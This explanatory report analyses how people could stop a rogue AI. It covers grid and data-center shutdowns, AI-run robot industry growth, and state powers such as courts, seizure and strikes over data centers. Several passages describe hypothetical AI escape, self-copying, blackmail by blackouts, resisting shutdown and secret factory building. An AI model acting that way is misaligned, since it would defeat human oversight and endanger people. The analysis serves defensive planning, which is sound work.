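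An AI might run in ten data centers at known sites, with no copies elsewhere. At 200 MW each, the sites would draw 2 GW, about half of what left PJM's grid on July 22. Crews would first cut the network links so that the AI couldn't copy itself out, then disconnect the sites from the grid and disable the generators, which could otherwise keep the AI running for up to four more days. People would lose whatever services the ten sites provided, and perhaps a few would die as a result, but they would still have electricity. The threat of a shutdown is therefore credible against almost any serious demand the AI might make.

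Suppose the AI has copies in offices, hospitals, phones and small server rooms everywhere, and grid operators can only black out whole regions. The Iberian deaths come to about 3 per million people. At that rate, a ten-hour worldwide blackout would kill about 25,000 people, and a 96-hour blackout would kill about 240,000 if deaths rose only in proportion to its length. The 96-hour blackout would end just as the best-supplied data centers were running out of fuel. A blackout long enough to search the world's computers might last months, and stored copies of the AI might still return afterward. At Puerto Rico's rate of excess deaths, a blackout that long would kill about 7 million people. The true number would surely be much higher, since there would be no mainland to send help.

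The table gives rough numbers for both cases and for a third, in which the AI is just as widespread but operators can disconnect large data centers separately. The chances of success and the harm in the cases with targeted cuts are guesses.

| Situation | Deaths from the cut (H) | Chance it works (p) | Deaths that yielding must exceed (H/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten isolated data centers | 100 | 90% | about 110 |
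| AI everywhere, only general blackouts possible | 7 million | 10% | 70 million |
| AI everywhere, large data centers on separate switches | 1,000 | 30% | about 3,300 |

If general blackouts were the only option, people could credibly threaten an AI that was about to kill everyone, but not one that made smaller demands. The AI could demand a new data center one month and an exemption from an inspection the next, and refusing any single demand would not be worth a blackout that killed millions of people. By the time the demands added up to control of the world, people might no longer be able to cut the power.

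Being able to cut power to data centers separately changes who suffers more, because data centers use so little of the world's electricity. The IEA expects their share to be about 3 percent in 2030. A general blackout would also deprive people of the other 97 percent, whereas a selective one could take away most of the AI population's computing power and leave homes, hospitals and water pumps running. Some copies would survive on smaller machines, but there would be far fewer of them, and people would still have phones and lights while searching for them. Operators could also disconnect data centers a few at a time, which makes the threat of further cuts believable at every step. People would still lose the AIs' work, and that loss could be large.

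Some of the equipment for selective cuts already exists. A Texas law requires new sites that use 75 MW or more to install shutoff equipment, Utility Dive reports. During a heat wave in May 2026, the US Department of Energy let the grid operator PJM order large customers to switch to their own generators, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*. Such orders spare other users from cuts, but an AI in a data center with diesel generators keeps running. A switch meant to stop an AI must also disable the backup supply.

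Operators would also have to avoid cutting too much at once. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that 2,970 MW of demand left the grid in the first wave on July 22. This pushed up the voltage, and a further 1,099 MW of data centers disconnected in response. The grid stayed up, as it had in July 2024 when 60 Virginia data centers disconnected together. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, records that frequency returned to normal about four minutes after the 2024 event. The grid might not withstand a sudden loss of tens of gigawatts. Investigators blamed runaway voltage for the Iberian blackout, so a badly executed selective cut could cause a general blackout.

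A switch inside the chips would disable them without cutting power to the grid. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid license. The center's researchers said that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attacks and that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip.

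The first row of the table may not stay accurate for long. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely ever to require cutting off only two or three data centers, because an AI that has escaped from one will probably have spread to many. He describes a brief period in which an escaped AI is already capable but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, a threat to cut it off has to rely on switches that people installed earlier.

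People can also make the threat more credible by preparing to live through it. Gruetzemacher recommends national plans for food, medicine and backup power, partly so that leaders will dare to order a shutdown. In the formula, halving H halves the loss that would justify a shutdown. Leaders could instead commit in advance by setting an automatic trigger, but he considers this generally unsuitable for blackouts of whole countries, because a false alarm would be a catastrophe. He allows for exceptions when people have already lost much of their ability to respond.

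Even a credible threat to cut the power may not deter an AI that expects to be restarted, because a month without power would only delay it. Deletion is a stronger threat, but only if people can find every copy. A shutdown should also deter an AI more if people would use the month to replace it with a different model. People could instead offer to preserve the AI's weights if it surrenders, which would give it a reason to surrender.

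### When the AI holds the switch

An AI that had taken over a grid's control systems could make the same threat against people, even if it couldn't win a war. It might black out one city in January and offer to restore the heating in return for something that seemed minor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

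The same test of credibility applies to the AI, which would pass it easily for the first few days because its data centers would run on diesel while people sat in the dark. But if the blackout hit everyone, the AI's position would get worse once the fuel ran out, so people who could hold out for a week might outlast it. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, a day less than the best-stocked data centers can run, while Sweden recommends enough for a week.

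An AI with fine control over the grid would avoid this problem by blacking out cities while keeping its own data centers supplied. Selective disconnection helps whichever side controls it. The AI would still need the workers who run its power plants, but it could threaten many other people with blackouts.

The best defense is a grid that people can operate by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored power within about six hours. Threatening an outage that people can reverse that quickly gives an attacker little leverage. The companies could recover quickly because they still had enough staff who knew how to run the equipment without computers. A utility that has automated those jobs may have manual controls but no one to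 operate them. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power systems keep a physical shutdown that no one can bypass by hacking alone, and that restarting them should require two people on site. That would protect against both an AI that refused to be turned off and one that tried to cut off everyone else's power.

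## How fast AI-run industry could build robots and weapons

The ability to cut the power helps people only until an AI population has its own power plants and factories. Today humans own all the world's factories. How long that advantage would last depends on how fast automated factories could build more automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process the industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note they describe as rough.

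### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to start with human workers. An AI would direct them through phones or other sensors, as in Cotra's example of workers with earpieces, and reorganize whole factories. This needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at managing. Three gains multiply:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

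The estimated increase in physical output is roughly tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor in the estimate comes from office workers who take manual jobs after AI replaces them.

A tenfold increase is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they have the best workers and machines, so multiplying the factors counts some of the gain twice. Twice as many people working several times as fast would also need more tools, steel and electricity. People would still do the physical work at this stage, so they could refuse to do it.

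Once people are working about as well as they can, further growth requires robots that can do every physical job, including making more robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, without any single machine copying itself. The robot doubling time is how long it takes for the robots and the factories that make them to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, both assuming today's hardware and plenty of capable AI to run it.

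One way to estimate how fast AI-run industry could grow is to compare factories' capital with their output. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value they added that year. If they put all that added value into new factories and machines, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other way is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But making more robots would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They shorten it again to about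 one year because AI would do the mental work that people are now paid to do in making robots.

Their main text therefore gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix with these calculations ends with a more cautious estimate of "on the order of a few years". The payback estimate also assumes that robots would keep earning human wages, but those wages would fall once millions of robots competed for the same jobs. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that such high returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than their own earnings would allow. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled about every two years.

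Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The last stage they describe is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything and double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can. That stage is much more speculative, but humans could lose their lead long before it.

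### A growth rate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, arrives at a similar speed from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. The analysis uses US government input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings.

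An invented economy with one industry shows how such tables give a doubling time. Suppose the industry has $100 of machines and produces $150 of goods a year. It uses up $60 of them as materials, which leaves $90. If people consume four-fifths of that, or $72, and another $15 replaces worn-out machines, only $3 is left for new ones. The economy grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years. If nobody consumes anything, $75 goes into new machines, and with continuous reinvestment the economy doubles in

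ln 2 / 0.75 ≈ 0.92 years

or about eleven months. A real economy can't do this today because it would soon run out of workers for the new machines. Once factories can make the workers too, that limit disappears.

With many industries, each must produce enough for all the others as they grow together. In simplified form, the condition is

x = Ax + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives what each uses up per unit of output (including wear), B gives the stock of equipment and buildings it needs per unit of output, and g is the growth rate. Robots and chips take the place of workers and count as equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth such an economy can sustain, and the doubling time is then ln 2 / g.

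Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 would double its output roughly every year. Doubling would still take well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate.

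The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they thank Binder for pointing them to the method of comparing capital with output, and both studies assume robots that can do the work. The tables still add evidence that no ordinary industry, such as steel or machine tools, would hold growth far below the yearly rate.

The yearly rate also applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because the world has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make many more. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. If the automated sector began as 1 percent of world industry and doubled every year while the rest stood still, it would take between six and seven years to match the rest.

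### What could slow it down

Permits and regulations would delay the build-out, but Binder doubts that they would stop it, because if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one, and a country that gave them up would fall behind one that didn't. This is a good argument that somebody would eventually build the factories, but a five-year delay would still extend the human lead by five years. For now, the Chinese government could cause much of the delay by itself, since Chinese makers account for about 97 percent of humanoid shipments, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*.

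Construction times matter most at the start of the scale-up. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. These times assume human managers and builders, so AI might shorten them.

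Binder calculates that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little to slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of the automated economy's output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, though coal and gas would last longer. New supply could still be slow to arrive, because a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. An economy doubling every year would double several times in that period, unless AI made exploration and construction much faster.

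Energy is a tighter limit. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Without fossil fuels, the whole automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong version of Davidson and Hadshar's note, gave a reason for this: a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. Good modern panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. If the number of panels doubled every year, making new ones would use about 69 percent of all the power. If it doubled every two years, the share would fall to 35 percent.

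Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. That would work only if people were willing to switch and could learn the job. Relying on people for that task would also leave human workers with some bargaining power throughout the first four doublings of production.

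The largest uncertainty is whether the robots would work. Lee's doubts about robot hands and repairs apply to all of these estimates. Binder replies that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and that amputees with simple split-hook hands can farm and weld. Machines could also have tools attached directly to their arms instead of fingers. This is a strong answer for much factory work, and if a tenfold rise in robot costs would hardly slow growth, robots that wore out ten times as fast might not slow it much either. But nobody has yet run a whole industry this way, from mine to finished product, and the argument about costs doesn't apply if robots can't do a necessary job at all.

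*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with a much longer delay. In a simple economy with one mental and one physical task, computers take over the mental task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. The 80-year gap depends on an assumption about how much more computing the physical task requires, so the example illustrates how long human labor could remain necessary but is poor evidence that it will remain necessary that long.

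### From 20,000 robots to 160 million

Robots that could police everyone on Earth at the usual rule of thumb for occupying armies would have to number about 160 million, before any savings from surveillance or longer working hours. The time needed to build them is

years = T × log₂(target / starting stock)

where T is the doubling time in years. From 20,000 capable robots, the stock has to grow 8,000-fold, which takes about 13 doublings. That is 13 years at one doubling a year and 6.5 years at two.

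A stock of 20,000 is about the number of humanoids that one company, AgiBot, had produced by September 2026, according to Global Times. None of those robots could yet repair a power line or hold a city, so the timeline in this example starts only when robots can do such work.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000, about a twofold difference. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from an industry report cited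 in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest count, which is more than 16,000 for the third quarter alone.

Much larger differences in the starting stock change the answer substantially. Factories already have 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Reaching 160 million from there would take only five doublings.

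| Capable robots at the start | Doublings to 160 million | Years at one doubling a year | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 13 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 million | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 million | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Most of those 5 million machines are fixed arms that could not patrol a street. They could help build robots that can, so a large robot industry shortens the time needed to produce mobile robots. But the stock of industrial robots is growing slowly. It rose by 9 percent in 2025 and took about seven years to double, and the federation expects yearly installations to rise only from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029.

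People might build a large starting stock of robots before AI could build them alone. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Two years of output at 10 million a year would provide the 20 million in the last row of the table. Their estimate would be higher if it included robots helping to build robots.

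The closest limit Denain and Rivière find is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. Present output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Going from 80 million robots to 160 million in one year would take 160 times that output. Makers don't need clean rooms to produce these gears, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. That would still be far too little to add 80 million robots in a year.

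Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* considers an even faster route, in which car companies convert their plants as they did in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, factories could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. At that rate, 160 million would take about two months. A reader with manufacturing experience objected that a robot with hundreds of precise moving parts is much harder to make than a car, and that the real bottleneck is a factory's network of suppliers. The shortage of reducers supports this objection. Todd's estimate is best read as an upper limit set by metal and factory space.

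A constant doubling time may be too pessimistic for the later years. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is the figure Davidson and Hadshar take from the economy as a whole, the 13 doublings take

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) + 1/16 ≈ 5.7 years

If the growth rate doubles only after every five, they take about 8 years. In both cases the first few doublings take up most of the time, and an AI population that inherited a robot industry from humans would skip them.

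### Building in secret

Lee doubts that a rogue AI could get through the early years unnoticed. In a comment on Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and a virtual workforce equal to a million people. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would realize what they were building and tell the government. It could build on a deserted island instead, but it would first have to build ports and airports there, and the United States would probably notice the stream of deliveries. Many small workshops could produce a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war takes "big iron", which requires larger plants.

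The arithmetic of doubling strengthens his argument. A secret project would have to start small, and 200 hidden robots would have to double nearly 20 times to reach 160 million. The project would also need products from hundreds of industries, and ordering them from human suppliers would leave records. Even if automation removed the workers who might talk, the trucks, power lines and waste heat would still be visible.

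Governments have found secret weapons plants before, but they haven't always stopped them. Syria spent years building a nuclear reactor in the desert, and Israel bombed it in 2007 before it began operating. American intelligence watched North Korea's nuclear program for decades, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Lee's argument depends on both detection and a government willing to act on it, and the evidence for detection is much stronger.

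Drones weaken the point about heavy weapons, because workshops can make drones that destroy tanks and matter in a major war. Denain and Rivière describe how production of small first-person-view drones rose to more than 2 million a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, starting in workshops with no traditional factory infrastructure. They think world production of all drones, about 16 million in 2025, could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. But Ukraine's drone makers had their government's support and could buy parts openly, so their success doesn't show that anyone could build a similar arsenal in secret. Drones also can't run a power station or govern a city.

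### Building in the open

An AI population may not need to hide the factories it runs. If people build the robot industry for ordinary reasons and hand its operation to AI, every factory will have a permit, a known owner and a use that officials approve of, so its deliveries will attract no suspicion. Inspectors can count the robots, but they can't tell from the count whose orders the robots would follow in a conflict.

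People would have strong reasons to build AI-run industry. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. Robots could build houses and hospitals as well as weapons. Governments would also fear falling behind, because if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this race, and whether one country could outgrow all the others combined.

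Civilian factories would provide much of what an army needs. During the Second World War, American car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft, and annual growth in fighter production rose from 25 percent to 180 percent. But even in wartime, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. An AI that already ran the suppliers, assembly lines and trucks could avoid much of that delay. Once a factory was ordered to retool, people might have only a few months' warning before it produced its first weapons.

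They would have had much earlier warning of the industry itself. If the number of robots doubled every year until it reached 160 million, there would be 5 million five years before the end and 20 million three years before it. Anyone could see those numbers, but most people would probably take them as good news about the economy.

Building in the open could eventually lead to what Cotra, in a post on Planned Obsolescence, calls AI production supremacy, the point when people would only get in the way of making AI. This is the last of her milestones, and it comes well after AI could survive without people. She expects AI to take over AI research first, then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, reaching supremacy would mostly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

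Cotra thinks supremacy in producing AI would extend to almost any physical contest with a measurable result, including launching rockets and blowing things up, because producing AI takes such a wide range of skills. By then, she writes, every country would be "wholly reliant on its entirely-automated military", and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

Her conclusion combines a claim about ability with one about politics. Machines that fight better without people give governments a reason to remove people from their armies, but governments could still refuse. There might also be several automated militaries run by AI systems with different aims, and a takeover by one could mean a war with the others. If companies kept people for the last few percent of each job, as Lee expected in his debate with Cotra, arms factories would still have some human workers. Keeping them would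 be hardest for a country whose rival had removed them. If the country fell one doubling behind in production, its rival would produce twice as much, and if it fell three doublings behind, eight times as much.

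## State power over data centers

A country that has fallen behind in building robots may still have some control over the AI that runs them if the chips are on its territory. Its government can inspect the data center, cut the power or send in the police. The machines that run the largest models are heavy, expensive and hard to hide, so governments can control them more easily than software, which anyone with the file can copy.

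A data center that draws 200 MW needs a high-voltage line, permits and rows of cooling equipment, so the utility and the local planning office know where it is. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, measured by the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. Those chips needed more than 10 GW, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which would bring the total to about 20 GW, or 100 sites of 200 MW each. Real sites vary a great deal in size and the stock has grown since, but most of the world's AI probably runs in hundreds or thousands of buildings.

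### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies heavily on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones, partly because of American export controls.

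Smuggling makes these counts less certain, and a government can't give orders about chips it doesn't know exist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total and about 4 percent of the world's.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to stop one of their models could therefore go to either the developer, which controls the model, or the cloud company, which controls the machines, and if one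 refused, it could turn to the other.

### From reporting duties to seizure

The table lists what an American government could do, from the mildest measure to the most severe. Most of the times are rough estimates.

| Lever | Who orders it | Who carries it out | How long it takes | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A legislature or regulator | The AI company | One to 15 days after an incident in California | State law; federal bills pending |
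| License | A regulator | The AI company, which must wait for approval | Weeks or months before release | Export law for chips; federal bills pending for models |
| Court order | A judge, at the request of a government or private plaintiff | The company's engineers | Hours for a temporary order, years for a final one | The courts' power to grant injunctions |
| Grid disconnection | The grid operator | The local utility | Minutes, plus up to four days on backup power | Laws on electricity emergencies |
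| Seizure | A judge, or a president with authority from Congress | Police or federal agents, with technical help | Hours to enter, days to take control | Search warrants; no general power to take over companies |
| Physical attack | The head of government | The armed forces | Hours or days for a known site | The right of self-defense and the laws of war |

Officials can't use their other powers on an AI they don't know about, so reporting requirements help, though they don't stop an AI by themselves. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even the shorter deadline is much longer than the time needed to copy a model, which is about 13 minutes for one terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second.

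Some companies have voluntarily accepted federal oversight by signing an accord with President Trump in September 2026. In December the White House's AI task force gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors may find problems early, but a voluntary accord gives officials no legal power to switch anything off.

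Three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, from July, required independent audits and incident reports and would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals.

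The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing this early matters because a rogue AI might escape from its developer's servers before anyone applied for a license to release it. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would wait 18 months. Of the measures Hashim and colleagues describe, a halting order comes closest to an off switch, but the company would still have to carry it out.

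Courts can act without a new law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice, and a case this large could take years. Even if the plaintiffs won, an order against developing new models might leave existing ones running.

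In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and can fine or jail people who disobey it. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop the malware. Within about ten days, signals from infected machines in the United States had fallen by almost 90 percent. This is a good precedent for legal speed, but a capable AI might work out a response, which Coreflood's simple software couldn't do.

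Cutting a data center's power requires less cooperation from the company. Utility Dive links the Texas law on large electricity users to the freeze of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running. The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, creates two emergency powers. When ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may direct a utility to make a large customer start its backup generators or reduce its demand. If the shortage forces utilities to cut customers off, they can also disconnect newer large sites.

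The law requires shutoff equipment for customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial users and critical natural gas facilities. The 75 MW threshold that Utility Dive reports applies instead to the law's rules for new connections and to a voluntary program that pays large users to cut demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

The law therefore puts a useful switch in place but doesn't authorize anyone to use it against an AI. ERCOT can act only when electricity is short, and a data center can comply by switching to its generators. The law also requires large sites to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. This less noticed provision might help more, because officials who wanted to stop an AI would need to know about those generators. The Federal Power Act, the basis for the Department of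 Energy's emergency orders, mentions shortages of power and fuel but adds "other causes", which a government could try to stretch to cover a rogue AI.

Seizure gives a government control of the machines themselves. In January 2012, American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a file-sharing company that rented more than 1,100 servers from a hosting company in Virginia. Federal agents copied some of the data and left the servers in place. The hosting company later complained that keeping them cost $9,000 a day. A large AI campus has far more equipment, so agents would almost certainly leave it in place and ask the company's engineers to help.

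A president who wanted to take over a whole company would face a harder legal problem. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' managers kept running the mills, now under government orders. The companies asked for a temporary restraining order the day after the seizure, but one judge refused it, and almost three weeks passed before another judge ruled against Truman. Less than two months after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. Two months would be plenty of time to shut down an AI, so a president might act first and lose in court afterwards, although a judge today might block a seizure within hours.

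### What the attacks on Gulf data centers did

Attacking data centers is the most severe way for a state to exert power over them, and Iran did so in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

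The strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS said they had damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage. Tom's Hardware also reported a power cut because of the fire risk. In the first few days, Fortune (2026) described the disruption as local and limited compared with the software failures that have taken AWS services down worldwide, and AWS said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. On March 24, AWS reported that drone activity had disrupted its service in Bahrain again, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

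The lasting damage was much worse than the early reports suggested. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. A cloud company divides a region into zones so that one can fail while the others keep working, but the war caused a common-mode failure in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage there spread across several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to survive.

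However, AWS also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Unlike a power cut, a physical attack can permanently destroy a stored model, but only if no copy exists elsewhere. An AI with copies in Ireland and Oregon would recover as those customers did, and probably faster.

Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who pointed out that an attacker can take a whole data center offline by destroying some of its chillers, without hitting the servers. Chillers and generators stand in the open, and data center security mostly consists of fences, cameras and guards against intruders on the ground. A government could shut down a data center on its own territory by sending technicians to turn off the cooling.

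The legal basis for an attack abroad depends largely on how the target is used. Under the laws of war, a building becomes a legitimate target when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon because it supported the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped make these data centers targets by using them for military purposes. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any American military computing. A state that bombed a foreign data center to stop a rogue AI would need a different justification, probably self-defense, and would have to persuade other governments that the danger was real and imminent.

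The attacks may also weaken states' power over data centers in future. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Emirates are rethinking how and where to build a planned 5 GW AI project. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centers in the region might need missile defenses. Data centers protected against Iranian drones would also be harder for anyone else to destroy, including a government trying to stop an AI that had taken control of them.

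### The host state and the owner's home state

The Gulf sites were in one country and belonged to a company from another, which gives two governments a claim over the same machines. The host state is the country where a data center stands. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that its claim rests on the territorial principle, which gives a state authority over what happens on its land. The owner's home state relies on the nationality principle, which covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act.

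These claims give the two governments different powers. Bahrain can cut the power to an Amazon data center or send police inside without Amazon's consent, but it may not know which customer is running what. The United States can't send police to Bahrain, but it can pressure Amazon, whose engineers can identify a customer and shut down that customer's machines remotely, in many countries at once.

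A provider can quickly cut off a customer from a distance. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The pressure to cut Nayara off came from the EU rather than from India, the host state, or the United States, Microsoft's home state. A company with customers in many countries may therefore have to answer to governments with conflicting demands.

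American and Chinese laws require companies to hand over certain data that they store abroad. Congress passed the American law in 2018, after Microsoft had spent years fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. These laws do not authorize a government to shut down a data center abroad, which would require another basis, such as sanctions.

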